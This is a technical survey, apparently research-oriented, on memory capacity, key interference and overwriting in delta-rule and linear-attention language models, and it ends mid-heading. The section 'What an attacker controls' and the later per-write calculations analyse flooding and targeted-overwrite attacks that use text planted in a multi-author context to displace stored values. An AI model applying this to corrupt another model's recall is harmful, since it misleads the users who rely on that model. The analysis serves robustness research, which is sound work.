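# Capacity limits and key collisions in delta-rule and linear-attention memories

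## How a weight matrix stores keys and values

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and needs some memory of what it has read to predict what comes next. The transformer, the standard design since 2017, keeps a separate record of every token, so its memory grows with the text. Another family of models, which includes linear attention and DeltaNet, keeps a fixed-size matrix or a small neural network and updates it with every token. Because these models store everything they have read in the same set of numbers, new entries can blur or replace old ones, either by accident or because someone wrote a text to make this happen.

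### Keys, values and queries

At each token, a layer of the model receives a vector x, a list of numbers that represents the token and some of its context. The layer multiplies x by three learned matrices to get a key k, a value v and a query q. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) uses the same three projections for transformers and for fixed-size memories. The key acts as the address where the value is stored, and the query as the address for the current lookup. Suppose a text gives a door code and the model has to recall it two pages later. The query at that point should resemble the key from the earlier sentence, and the value that comes back should help the model produce the right digits. Storage in a real model is seldom this simple. Training determines what the keys encode, and a stored pair need not match a single fact that a person would recognise.

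A transformer keeps all keys and values. It takes the dot product of the query q with each stored key (multiply the vectors entry by entry, then add up), and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one and are largest for the best matches. The output is the weighted average of the values. Irie and Gershman show that without the softmax, the output becomes V(Kᵀq), which equals (VKᵀ)q, where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values. The layer can therefore compute the state S = VKᵀ first and discard the individual vectors. S has d_v rows and d_k columns, where d_v and d_k are the lengths of a value and a key. The softmax lets the transformer distinguish sharply between many entries. Irie and Gershman point out that without it, even an endlessly growing list of keys and values can do no more than this one matrix.

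### Writing, reading and overwriting

A weight matrix stores a key k and its value v as the outer product vkᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢkⱼ. Reading it with a query q gives (vkᵀ)q = v(kᵀq), the value scaled by the dot product of key and query. This dot product is 1 when the query equals a key of length 1, so the read returns v exactly, and 0 when the query and key are orthogonal, so the read returns zero. The simplest memory adds these outer products together. It writes a pair with the additive rule, which replaces the current matrix S with S + vkᵀ, and reads by computing Sq.

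Suppose the key k₁ = (1, 0) is paired with the value v₁ = (3, 1), and k₂ = (0, 1) with v₂ = (2, 5). Writing both pairs to a matrix of zeros gives S = [3 2; 1 5], where the semicolon separates the rows. Reading with k₁ returns the first column, (3, 1), and reading with k₂ returns the second, (2, 5). Both reads are exact because the keys are orthogonal.

Now the text supplies a new value, (4, 0), for the old key k₁. The additive rule adds it to the old value, (3, 1), so the read-out becomes (7, 1), which matches neither value. The delta rule first reads the old value from memory and adds only the difference, (1, −1), so the read-out becomes (4, 0).

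| | State | Read-out under k₁ | Read-out under k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new write | [3 2; 1 5] | (3, 1) | (2, 5) |
| After the additive rule | [7 2; 1 5] | (7, 1) | (2, 5) |
| After the delta rule, β = 1 | [4 2; 0 5] | (4, 0) | (2, 5) |

The delta rule replaces S with S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ, where β is the write strength. At β = 0 the memory doesn't change, and at β = 1 the new value replaces the old one.

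### The delta rule as a gradient step

The formula follows from gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn: define an error, work out how it changes with each weight, and move every weight against that change. Here the error is half the squared distance between what the memory returns for k and what it ought to return:

L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖² = ½ Σᵢ (Σⱼ Sᵢⱼkⱼ − vᵢ)²

The weight Sᵢⱼ occurs only in the i-th bracket, where kⱼ multiplies it. The derivative of L with respect to Sᵢⱼ is therefore (Sk − v)ᵢkⱼ, and all these derivatives together form the matrix (Sk − v)kᵀ. One step of size β against it gives

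S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ,

which is the delta rule.

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares this derivation with the one for the additive rule. The additive rule is also a gradient step, but on the error −⟨Sk, v⟩, the negative dot product of read-out and value. The gradient of this error is −vkᵀ, regardless of how accurately the memory already returns v for k. So if a text repeats a pair, an additive memory stores it at double strength, while a delta-rule memory at β = 1 does not change, because its read-out already equals the value.

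Multiplying the updated state by k gives the new read-out for that key, Sk + β(v − Sk)(kᵀk). If the key has length 1, kᵀk is 1, and the new read-out is (1 − β) times the old read-out plus β times the new value. In the example, β = ½ would give (3.5, 0.5), halfway between the two. If the key has length 2, kᵀk is 4, and a write at β = 1 would give four times the new value minus three times the old read-out. Irie and Gershman warn that how keys and queries are treated directly affects stability, especially with the delta rule, and they recommend scaling both to length 1.

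The model computes β from the same vector x that yields the key and the value. Yang and colleagues pass a learned projection of x through a sigmoid, whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a trained DeltaNet can almost completely replace an old value but never fully. Irie and Gershman say the typical choice is now twice the sigmoid. This allows β up to 2 and lets the model carry out some computations that it otherwise could not, but when the model stores a value, any β above 1 moves the stored value past the new one.

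### When keys overlap

A space with d_k dimensions holds only d_k mutually orthogonal directions, two in the example. Texts have more tokens than that, so their keys can't all be orthogonal. When keys overlap, reading with one key also returns part of the values stored under the others, which is called interference. Suppose the second key in an additive memory had been (0.28, 0.96), which also has length 1 but has a dot product of 0.28 with k₁. Reading with k₁ would then return (3, 1) + 0.28 × (2, 5) = (3.56, 2.4).

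Whether the memory still holds the pair depends on the test. Exact recall requires the read-out to equal the stored value, (3, 1), so (3.56, 2.4) fails. Top-1 recall requires only that the read-out be closer to the stored value than to any other candidate. If the candidates are (3, 1) and (2, 5), the read-out passes, since it is about 1.5 from the first and 3.0 from the second. If the second key is changed to (0.6, 0.8), the read-out becomes (4.2, 4), which is closer to (2, 5), so top-1 recall fails too. A memory can therefore fail exact recall long before it fails top-1 recall. Top-1 recall is closer to what a language model needs, because the model ends by choosing one token from a list and can often tolerate inexact intermediate vectors. It is still only a proxy, because many more layers lie between the read-out and the chosen token.

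The extreme case of overlap is a key collision, in which two different inputs produce the same key or nearly the same key. Yang and colleagues use "collision" more loosely, for the crowding that begins when a sequence has more tokens than the key has entries. Crowding results from the number of pairs alone, but two inputs can collide even in an otherwise empty memory. Under the delta rule, if another input produces k₁, its value overwrites the first one, as in the table.

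### From correlation matrices to current models

Irie and Gershman trace the outer-product write and the matrix read to Kohonen's correlation matrix memory of 1972, with relatives from the 1960s. They trace the error-correcting delta rule, which signal-processing engineers have long used under the name least mean squares, to Widrow and Hoff in 1960. In 1991 and 1992 Schmidhuber introduced fast weight programmers, in which a slow network, whose weights normally stay fixed after training, updates the weights of a fast network as input arrives. In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues derived nearly the same equations starting from the transformer and named the result the linear transformer. A year later Schlag and colleagues spelled out the connection and replaced the additive write with the delta rule to create DeltaNet. Their training algorithm had to process text one token at a time, which kept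 the models small. Yang and colleagues found a way to process many tokens in parallel and trained a DeltaNet of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It predicted text better than Mamba and GLA, two strong recurrent models of the time that lack the delta rule.

In *Linear Attention Architectures*, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) point out that DeltaNet can correct the value under one key but cannot clear its memory more broadly. Decay gates make this possible. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole state by a number α between 0 and 1 before each write, so every stored pair fades a little, even if it is unrelated to the new token. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate decay factor for each entry of the key, so some directions can fade faster than others. In both designs, β still controls both how much of the old value is removed and how much of the new one is added. *Gated DeltaNet-2*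 (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) uses a separate gate for each. All these models compute their gates, like β, with learned functions of the input.

Some of the largest open models now use these memories. Alibaba's Qwen line adopted Gated DeltaNet with Qwen3-Next, according to Alibaba Cloud's release announcement, and kept it from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). Three Gated DeltaNet layers alternate with one layer of ordinary attention. The 60-layer Qwen3.5 model described in Raschka's *hybrid attention* repeats this group 15 times, so it has 45 delta-rule layers. The first open Qwen4 weights came out on 4 December 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) mentions a combination of linear and sparse attention but does not name the update rule. It is probably Gated DeltaNet, since LMSYS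 reports it in the preview of the Qwen4 architecture.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI also uses delta-rule layers in Kimi Linear, a model of 48 billion parameters with 20 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 7 of another kind. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its model card lists 69 delta-rule layers out of 93. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, keeps all 69. He also lists GLM-5.3-Flash, from another model line, as using Kimi Delta Attention.

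None of these models relies on the matrix alone. In K3 the other 24 layers attend to the full preceding text, and in K3.1 Pro a learned selector picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. Those layers may therefore still have access to a pair that is lost from every delta-rule state, so damage to the matrix memory may not affect the answer.

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) also updates its memory with a gradient step, but replaces the matrix with a small neural network of one or more layers. The model computes a key and a value for each token it reads, then updates the network's weights with a gradient step on the squared recall error. Momentum carries part of earlier steps forward, and a forgetting gate shrinks the old weights. If the network is a single matrix and there is no momentum or forgetting, the update is the delta rule. With two or more layers, the update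 is no longer the delta rule, and the calculations above do not apply directly, because the effect of a write on another pair depends on more than the dot product of the two keys.

### What an attacker controls

Flooding and targeted overwrites are different attacks on such a memory. Flooding makes the memory store many new pairs, which degrades the old ones indiscriminately. A targeted overwrite replaces the value of one chosen pair by writing under its key or one close to it. The last row of the table is a small example of a targeted overwrite, and the row above it shows why the update rule matters to the attacker. To turn (3, 1) into (4, 0) in an additive memory, an attacker would have to write the difference (1, −1), and so would have to know the old value. The delta rule subtracts the old value automatically, so the attacker only needs to write the new value under the right key.

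Hitting the key is the hard part, because the attacker supplies text and the memory stores vectors. The model's learned projections, which the attacker cannot change, turn each token's vector x into a key, a value, a write strength β and, in gated models, a decay rate. The attacker has to find text that produces the target key, a β near 1 and the replacement value together. Context makes this harder, because the same sentence can produce different keys at different points in a document. Beyond the first layer, x already reflects earlier tokens, and many designs, including Titans, also mix neighbouring positions after the projection.

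The attacker has some advantages, starting with short keys. Models usually split a layer's key among several heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism with a state each, so the key in any one head is much shorter than x. A linear projection onto a shorter vector sends many different inputs to the same key, and scaling keys to length 1 merges still more, so collisions between vectors must exist. Whether any text, readable or not, produces a useful collision is an empirical question, because a finite vocabulary reaches only some of the possible vectors x. With open weights, as for the Qwen and Kimi models, an attacker can run the model on many drafts, inspect the resulting keys and write strengths, and keep the drafts that work. With a closed model, the attacker sees only the outputs.

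Each token writes a key-value pair to every head of every delta-rule layer. If the 96 attention heads listed on Kimi's model card apply to its delta-rule layers, K3 maintains 69 × 96 = 6,624 separate states. Replacing a value in one state may have no effect that a user would notice, so an attack on the model's answer probably has to alter many states at once to succeed.

Finally, the attacker's text and the victim's must pass through the same memory. In Irie and Gershman's formulation the state starts at zero for each sequence, and systems normally clear it between contexts, so text from one user's conversation is gone before the next user arrives. The realistic case is a context with several authors, such as when an assistant reads its user's instructions and then a web page, e-mail or tool output written by a stranger. Yang and colleagues show that a delta-rule state is still a sum of outer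 products, one for each token, and none of these terms records who wrote the token.

A targeted overwrite also has to come after the victim's pair and before the query that looks it up, because under the delta rule a later write by the victim would replace the attacker's value. The weights of a Titans memory keep changing after training, but Behrouz and colleagues describe this memory as contextual, with an output that depends entirely on the context. They keep lasting knowledge of the task in separate parameters that stay fixed while the model is in use. One user's text should therefore not carry over to the next user, unless an operator saves the memory's weights after one session and loads them for another user.

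## Proofs of how many pairs fit

Flooding can only work if a memory runs out of room. Its capacity depends on what counts as recall and on how the matrix was formed. For keys and values of length 128, the proofs give limits of 128, about 350 or about 1,160 pairs. The limit of 128 holds for every set of keys, but the two larger ones assume random keys, which an attacker need not supply.

### Exact recall

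Exact recall of n pairs means that S satisfies SK = V, where the columns of K and V are the keys and values. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Titans, treats this as a system of linear equations. Each of the n values has d_v entries to match, so there are n × d_v equations. The unknowns are the d_v × d_k entries of S. If the keys are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for any values. A space with d_k dimensions contains at most d_k linearly independent vectors, so the memory can hold at most d_k pairs with linearly independent keys, whatever rule produced the matrix. Longer values don't change this limit, because each row of S separately produces one entry of the value.

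In the earlier example, an additive memory stored (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and (2, 5) under the overlapping key (0.28, 0.96), and returned (3.56, 2.4) for the first key. The matrix [3 1.21; 1 4.92] returns both values correctly, up to rounding, so overlap alone does not rule out exact recall. No other matrix does this, so a third pair fits only if its value is the one this matrix already returns for its key. For the key (0.6, 0.8), that value is (2.77, 4.53), and if the text supplies any other, at least one of the three read-outs must be wrong.

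The limit is a maximum, and similar keys can make it hard to reach. If two keys have a dot product of 0.99, the difference between them has a length of only about 0.14. S must stretch this short vector about sevenfold to map it to the full difference between the two values, and it stretches any error in the query by the same factor. If the two keys are identical and the values differ, no matrix returns both values, so even a memory with room for 128 pairs can't store these two.

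*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) states that once the number of distinct pairs in DeltaNet exceeds the capacity, new writes overwrite old ones along the directions that their keys share, and the model can no longer recover an early pair exactly. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) gives a capacity of d², but this counts single numbers rather than whole values. Its memory uses a key and a value together as the address of one number, and a d × d state can store d² such numbers. An ordinary memory with d = 128 also stores 128² = 16,384 numbers, as 128 values with 128 entries each.

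### Noise in an additive memory

If all keys have length 1, reading an additive memory with kᵢ returns

Skᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (kⱼᵀkᵢ) vⱼ,

which is the right value plus noise from all the other pairs. For random keys it is easy to work out how much noise to expect. The squared entries of a key of length 1 add up to 1, so each of the d_k entries contributes 1/d_k on average. The same holds for the squared component of one random key along another, so (kⱼᵀkᵢ)² also averages 1/d_k. If the values are independent, equally long and as likely to point one way as the other, the cross terms between them cancel on average. The squared length of the noise is then (n − 1)/d_k times the squared length of the value, and the noise-to-signal ratio is about n/d_k. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, get the same ratio for Gaussian keys whose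 lengths vary.

At d_k = 128, thirteen pairs give a ratio of 0.1, so the noise is about a third as long as the value. The noise keeps growing with each write, with no abrupt change when the ratio reaches 1 at 128 pairs. Zhong and colleagues conclude that reliable recall needs a key length at least on the order of the number of pairs.

That is too pessimistic for top-1 recall, because the noise spreads over all d_v dimensions of the value space and only its component towards a wrong candidate can make that candidate win. This component is typically smaller than the whole noise by a factor of √d_v. If keys and values both have d dimensions and each value has length 1, the component's standard deviation with n stored pairs is √(n/d)/√d = √n/d. With 350 pairs and d = 128, the noise is 1.65 times as long as the value, but its component along any one wrong candidate is typically about 0.15.

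### The threshold for top-1 recall

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) used this effect to prove that, up to logarithmic factors, top-1 capacity grows with d², the number of entries in the matrix, rather than with d. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since found the exact asymptotic threshold.

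They draw n keys and n values independently from a Gaussian distribution, scaled so that every vector has a length close to 1. For a query kᵢ, each candidate value vⱼ gets the score vⱼᵀSkᵢ, and the right value has to score highest for all n keys. Among candidates of equal length, the one with the highest score is also the one closest to the read-out, so this is top-1 recall as defined earlier, with the n stored values as the candidates. The threshold is

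d² = 2n ln n,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If d² stays above this line by any fixed percentage as n and d grow, the probability that some matrix recalls every pair approaches 1. If it stays below by a fixed percentage, the probability that any matrix does so approaches 0.

A short calculation makes the formula plausible. In an additive memory, the right value scores about 1, and the scores of the wrong values are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of √n/d. The largest of n independent Gaussian numbers lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. The right value therefore has the highest score if 1 exceeds √(2 ln n) × √n/d, that is, if d² > 2n ln n. The logarithm appears because the right value's score must exceed the largest of the wrong scores, not just a typical one.

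This calculation describes a typical key, and the additive rule recalls typical keys up to the threshold. Recalling every key is harder because the right value's score also fluctuates. The difference between a right score and a wrong one has mean 1 and variance 2n/d², so it is negative with probability about exp(−d²/4n). With n keys and n − 1 competitors each, there are almost n² such differences. The expected number of negative ones is about exp(2 ln n − d²/4n), which tends to zero if d² exceeds 8n ln n by a fixed percentage. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the additive rule recalls every pair under this condition, and they remark that the constant 8 cannot be lowered for that rule.

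The proof that the best matrix needs only the constant 2 starts with the additive matrix and corrects its errors. It stores all pairs additively in most of the coordinates, finds the keys whose right value loses or wins by too little, and uses the remaining coordinates to add a correction for each of those keys. The proof that no matrix works below the threshold is by contradiction. If a matrix S retrieves every pair correctly, it must have a positive inner product with (vᵢ − vⱼ)kᵢᵀ for every right value vᵢ and wrong value vⱼ. Below the threshold, some of these matrices add up to zero when multiplied by suitable positive weights. The inner product of S with this sum would have to be both zero and positive, so no such S exists.

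### How the best matrix beats the additive rule

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently found the same threshold in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*. In the original problem, all keys share the same candidates, which makes the n requirements dependent on one another. They studied a decoupled version in which each key has its own competitors. A fixed matrix then puts the right value first for one key with probability 1/n, and for all n keys with probability (1/n)ⁿ = exp(−n ln n). The matrix has only d² free entries to offset these odds, so n ln n can grow only in proportion to d². A statistical physics calculation put the threshold at n ln n = d²/2. Giorlandino and colleagues later proved this for the decoupled problem, starting from a draft proof generated by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Their proof and the one by Barnfield and colleagues for the original problem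 together show that the two problems have the same capacity.

The statistical-physics approach also shows how the best matrix stores more pairs than an additive memory. If scores are measured in standard deviations of the wrong scores, the strongest wrong score is about √(2 ln n). In an additive memory, the right scores average d/√n but vary as much around that average as the wrong scores do around zero. At the additive rule's limit, d² = 8n ln n, the average right score is √(8 ln n), twice the strongest wrong score. This margin is necessary because some right scores fall far below the average. The best matrix makes the right scores almost equal and places them just above √(2 ln n), while leaving the wrong scores as they were. Giorlandino and colleagues saw this pattern in the score distributions of matrices they trained at d = 150. Because the average right score no longer has to be twice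 the strongest wrong score, the memory can hold about four times as many pairs.

A model that reads its text once cannot compute this matrix, because the proof first stores all the pairs and then goes back to repair the ones that failed. The trained matrices in both papers also come from repeated optimisation over the full set of pairs. The results on exact recall require revisiting the pairs too. Behrouz and colleagues show in *ATLAS* that gradient descent converges to an exact solution if each step uses all the pairs, and *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* has a similar result for cycling through the pairs repeatedly. A delta-rule layer sees each token once and corrects only the pair it is currently writing. Its capacity can't exceed that of the best matrix, but it may be far lower, and how long a pair survives in a single pass has to be calculated separately.

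### The numbers for d = 128

A key length of 128 is common for a single head. The formulas then give:

| Kind of recall | Condition | Pairs at d = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, linearly independent keys | n ≤ d | 128 |
| Top-1 for every pair, additive rule, random keys | d² = 8n ln n | about 350 |
| Top-1 for every pair, best matrix, random keys | d² = 2n ln n | about 1,160 |
| The same with a conjectured correction | d² = n(2 ln n − 3 ln ln n) | about 1,830 |

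Only the first row is exact at this size. The two formulas below it describe the limit as n and d grow to infinity, which real memories approach very slowly. Giorlandino and colleagues found in experiments that trained matrices stored more pairs than the formula allows, and they expect the relative error to shrink only about as fast as 1/ln n.

The correction in the last row is a conjecture by Barnfield and colleagues. They looked for a correction because matrices trained at seven values of d reached the transition at more pairs than the asymptotic formula predicts. A simplified model with independent scores suggested the term −3 ln ln n, and the coefficient that best fitted the training results was −2.97. The conjecture doesn't specify smaller terms, which could noticeably shift the estimate of 1,830 at d = 128.

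For the additive rule, the error at this size is probably in the opposite direction. A wrong value's score also includes the dot products of the two values and of the two keys. Barnfield and colleagues can neglect both terms in the limit, but at d = 128 the sum of these terms has a standard deviation of 0.125, nearly as large as the 0.146 from all the other pairs when n is 350. A rough calculation that includes them suggests an additive memory would lose one or two of its 350 pairs. So 350 is a fair estimate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it for a matrix this small.

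The repair construction is even further from practical sizes, because the share of coordinates it reserves for corrections shrinks very slowly, as (ln n)^(−1/8). With d = 128 and n = 1,160, it would reserve 100 of the 128 coordinates. The evidence that a real 128 × 128 matrix can hold over a thousand random pairs therefore comes more from the training experiments than from the proof.

### Beyond the threshold

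When a memory holds more pairs than the threshold allows, the right values rank lower but do not disappear. This may be good enough inside a language model, where later layers can still choose among several strong candidates.

At d = 128, 4,096 random pairs are about three and a half times the asymptotic limit. In the approximation by Barnfield and colleagues, the right value of a typical pair in an additive memory outscores a fraction Φ(d/√n) of its competitors, where n is the number of pairs and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Here d/√n is 2, so the right value outscores 97.7% of them and ranks about 94th. Because the right scores fluctuate here too, the right value outscores only 37% of its competitors or fewer for one pair in a hundred.

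The paper also studies matrices trained for this looser goal. Its criterion, the Tail-Average Margin, requires the right value to beat the average of the strongest few percent of its competitors, rather than the single strongest. The paper's formulas imply that with 4,096 pairs, a matrix trained this way lets nearly every right value beat at least 95.9% of its competitors, and so rank about 170th or better. Compared with the additive memory, typical pairs do somewhat worse and the worst-ranked pairs do much better.

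For this criterion, capacity is proportional to d², without the logarithm. If the right value must beat the average of the top 1% of competitors, the limit is about 0.123 d², or roughly 2,000 pairs at d = 128. Each right value then ranks among the top 20 or so. These results are also asymptotic and allow a vanishing share of the pairs to fail, but they suggest that flooding the memory with random pairs degrades recall of the old pairs gradually, not all at once.

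### Longer keys through polynomial features

Key length limits exact recall, so Behrouz and colleagues propose in *ATLAS* to lengthen each key by replacing it with all products of its entries up to degree p. For p = 2, the key (a, b) becomes (1, a, b, a², ab, b²). A key of length d_k becomes one of length (d_k + p)!/(d_k! p!), which grows like d_kᵖ for fixed p. The rank argument still applies to the longer keys, so the limit for exact recall rises from d_k pairs to the order of d_kᵖ.

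With d_k = 128 and p = 2, the new keys have 8,385 entries. Computing them requires no extra learned projections, but the state must have 8,385 columns, so it is 65 times as large and holds 65 times as many pairs. Polynomial features therefore raise the capacity per entry of the original key but not per number stored in the state.

They also reduce interference between random keys. Zhong and colleagues give a general formula for the noise-to-signal ratio when a function κ(k, k′) replaces the dot product: n times the average of κ² over random pairs of keys, divided by the square of κ(k, k). If κ is the squared dot product and the keys have length 1, the ratio at d_k = 128 falls from n/128 to about n/5,500. With the exponential function used in softmax attention, the ratio is about n divided by 900 million by their approximation, which helps explain why transformers recall so precisely. But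 the matching feature vector is infinitely long, so no finite matrix can store pairs under it, and the transformer has to keep every key.

Polynomial features reduce the overlap between nearly identical keys much less than between nearly orthogonal ones. Squaring reduces a dot product of 0.1 to 0.01, but one of 0.99 only to 0.98. Two inputs that produce the same key also produce the same polynomial features, whatever the degree.

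### The limit from the number of bits

All the results above assume that the memory reads by multiplying a matrix by a vector. A cruder limit applies to any memory. A state of N numbers with b bits each has at most 2^(bN) settings, so it can carry at most bN bits about the text. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) proves this without any assumption about the update rule. For a model with several layers, it adds up the states of all layers.

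Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, converts the bits into a number of pairs. Suppose that each value is an independent random choice from V tokens and that the model answers each query correctly with a probability of at least 1 − ε. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error rates to information, the state must then hold at least (1 − ε)log₂V − 1 bits about each value. A state with Q bits can therefore support at most

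n ≤ Q / ((1 − ε)log₂V − 1)

pairs, provided that the denominator is positive. Zhou applies this to DeltaNet and also to Titans, where Q is the number of weights in the memory network times the bits per weight. No other limit in this section carries over so directly to a memory with several layers, whose actual capacity is better judged from measurements.

The bound is very loose. A 128 × 128 matrix with 16 bits per entry has 262,144 bits. For a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and 99% accuracy, the formula allows about 17,700 pairs, fifteen times the asymptotic top-1 limit. The gap arises because a linear memory uses less than one bit of each 16-bit entry. Picking one of n candidates takes log₂ n bits, so n pairs at the top-1 threshold take n log₂ n = d²/(2 ln 2) bits, or about 0.72 bits per matrix entry. At the additive rule's limit, the figure is 0.18 bits per entry.

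Zhou notes that the bound far exceeds practical recall for small models and gives the example of a two-layer model with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, for which the bound is 18,724 pairs. But the recall task in the same paper requires every pair to have a different token as its key, so with 32 tokens it can have at most 32 pairs. The bound proves that no fixed-size memory can keep up with an ever-growing text, but it is little help in predicting when a particular memory will begin to fail.

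### Random keys and chosen keys

The rank bound and the information bound hold for every set of keys, as long as the values can be arbitrary. The top-1 threshold holds only for random keys, and the number of pairs that fit can be much higher or lower for other keys. If every key has length 1 and every value equals its key, the identity matrix gives the right value the highest score for any number of distinct keys, even in two dimensions. If two identical keys have different values, no matrix of any size can give the right value the highest score for both.

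Giorlandino and colleagues point out that the threshold for the best matrix stays the same if Gaussian keys vary more in some directions than in others, provided that they vary in all of them, because the matrix can undo the stretching. The additive rule cannot undo it, so its noise increases as the keys become concentrated in fewer directions.

The threshold also assumes that each key has its own value. Nichani and colleagues warn that when many keys share a value, the capacity may drop from the order of d² to as low as d. With two candidate values, v₁ and v₂, which one the memory returns for a key k depends only on the sign of (v₁ − v₂)ᵀSk, a weighted sum of the key's d entries. Only these d weights affect the choice, however many entries S has, and they can sort only a number of random keys proportional to d. In ordinary text, many keys do share values because the same words recur.

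An attacker can choose keys and values that are much further from random. In an additive memory with d_k = 128, one key that has a dot product of 0.5 with the victim's key adds 0.25 to the noise-to-signal ratio, as much as 32 random keys. The attacker can also store the same value each time, so the contributions add up instead of partly cancelling as random ones would. Ten such writes shift the victim's read-out by five times the attacker's value, while ten random pairs typically shift it by about 0.28 times the length of a value.

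## Calculations of what one write does to a stored pair

Capacity limits concern many pairs at once, but an attacker who wants to change one value needs to know how far a single write moves the read-out of a stored pair. For the delta rule, a line of algebra gives the exact change, whatever else the memory contains.

### The change at one key caused by a write at another

Suppose the memory holds a pair under the key k, and the text supplies a new pair (k′, v′). The delta rule adds β(v′ − Sk′)k′ᵀ to the state S. Multiplying this addition by k gives

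change at k = β (k′ᵀk) (v′ − Sk′).

The write error, v′ − Sk′, is the new value minus what the memory returned for the new key just before the write. The write moves the old read-out by this vector multiplied by the write strength β and the dot product k′ᵀk. For keys of length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them.

The memory from the earlier example, [3 2; 1 5], returns (3, 1) for k₁ = (1, 0) and (2, 5) for k₂ = (0, 1). Suppose the next write pairs the key (0.6, 0.8) with the value (4, 0), and β = 1. Before the write, the memory returns (3.4, 4.6) for this key, so the write error is (0.6, −4.6). The write damages both stored pairs, moving the read-out under k₁ by 0.6 times this error, to (3.36, −1.76), and the read-out under k₂ by 0.8 times this error, to (2.48, 1.32).

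The write changes the read-out at the new key by β(v′ − Sk′). In *Memory by Design*, Dowling, Jeon and colleagues (2026) divide the length of the change at the old key by the length of the change at the new key. For both the delta rule and the additive rule, this ratio equals the dot product of the two keys. If the dot product is 0.9, the write moves the read-out at the old key nine tenths as far as the read-out at the new key.

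The formula does not include the number of stored pairs or any measure of how well the text supported the old pair. β does not supply that measure, because DeltaNet and related models predict β from the current token, not from confidence in the stored association (*Kalman Delta Networks*, 2026).

If the new key is orthogonal to the stored key, the old read-out doesn't change, however large the write error. Gated models are a partial exception because their decay shrinks the old read-out at every write, whatever the new key is.

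The same dependence on overlap appears when training stores facts in a model's ordinary weights. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives an example in which teaching a model that a place called Bergadena is in Greece shifts its answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar keys. Teaching it that "Loc_fcfb46ee" is in Greece involves an equally strong update, but that label's key hardly overlaps with Milan's, so the answer for Milan barely changes. The paper also ranked four kinds of new keys by their overlap with stored keys before training, and this ranking exactly matched the order of forgetting afterwards. Fine-tuning is much slower than a write during reading, so this result supports the overlap rule but does not measure a delta-rule state.

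### Repeated writes under the same key

If the new key equals the old one, a single write at β = 1 replaces the old value v with the new value v′, as in the first worked example. If the memory held only this pair, its state changes from vkᵀ to v′kᵀ and no longer depends on v.

With a smaller β, each write leaves 1 − β of the old value, so (1 − β)ʳ of it remains after r writes. At β = 0.5, five writes bring it below 5%. At β = 0.1 this takes 29 writes, and at β = 0.02 about 148. In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) found similarly small steps, typically between about 0.001 and 0.04, in the layers of two trained models that use a modified delta rule.

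The attacker's writes move the read-out along a straight line from v to v′, and past the midpoint it is closer to v′. If v and v′ are the only plausible candidates, top-1 recall then returns the attacker's value, so the attacker doesn't have to remove 95% of the old one. At β = 0.02, the read-out passes the midpoint at the 35th write.

Thirty-five writes of the new value outweigh the old one even if the victim's text repeated the pair a thousand times, because repetition under the delta rule brings the stored value closer to v but never beyond it. A pair that the victim wrote only a few times is easier to replace, since at β = 0.02 the memory has stored only part of v. After ten writes of the old value, nine writes of the new one outweigh it.

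In an additive memory, r writes of v and s writes of v′ under the same key give the read-out rv + sv′. For v′ to outweigh v, the attacker has to write it more often than the victim wrote v, and the old value still stays in the sum at full strength. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* says that later additive writes can bury an earlier value but never revise it.

Hu gives a closed form for the case in which both values get equally many writes. Start with an empty memory, write the old value r times and then the new value r times, always under the same key of length 1. With q = (1 − β)ʳ, the first r writes build up the read-out (1 − q)v. The next r writes shrink this by the factor q and add (1 − q)v′, which gives

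Sk = (1 − q)(qv + v′).

The old value always has the smaller weight, because q is less than 1. To measure the advantage of the new value, Hu takes the cosine similarity between the read-out and v′ and subtracts the cosine similarity between the read-out and v. If the two values are orthogonal and have length 1, this margin is

m = (1 − q)/√(1 + q²).

A margin of 1 means the read-out points exactly along the new value, and a margin of 0 means it is equally aligned with the old and new values. At β = 0.02, one write of each value gives a margin of 0.014, 35 writes of each give about 0.45, and 148 give about 0.95. For small β, the number of writes needed for a given margin grows roughly as 1/β. The additive rule gives a margin of 0 for any number r of writes of each value.

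These counts assume that each write uses the state left by the previous one. Hu notes that the reference implementation of test-time-training (TTT) layers, close relatives of Titans, processes tokens in chunks and computes all the errors in a chunk from the state at its start. Under the plain delta rule with chunks of 16 tokens, 16 identical writes would leave 1 − 16β of the old value, or 68% at β = 0.02, instead of the 72% that remains after 16 successive writes. With larger steps, chunking can make the read-out overshoot the new value. At β = 0.1, one such chunk would give 1.6 times the new value minus 0.6 times the old one.

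### Keys that only partly match

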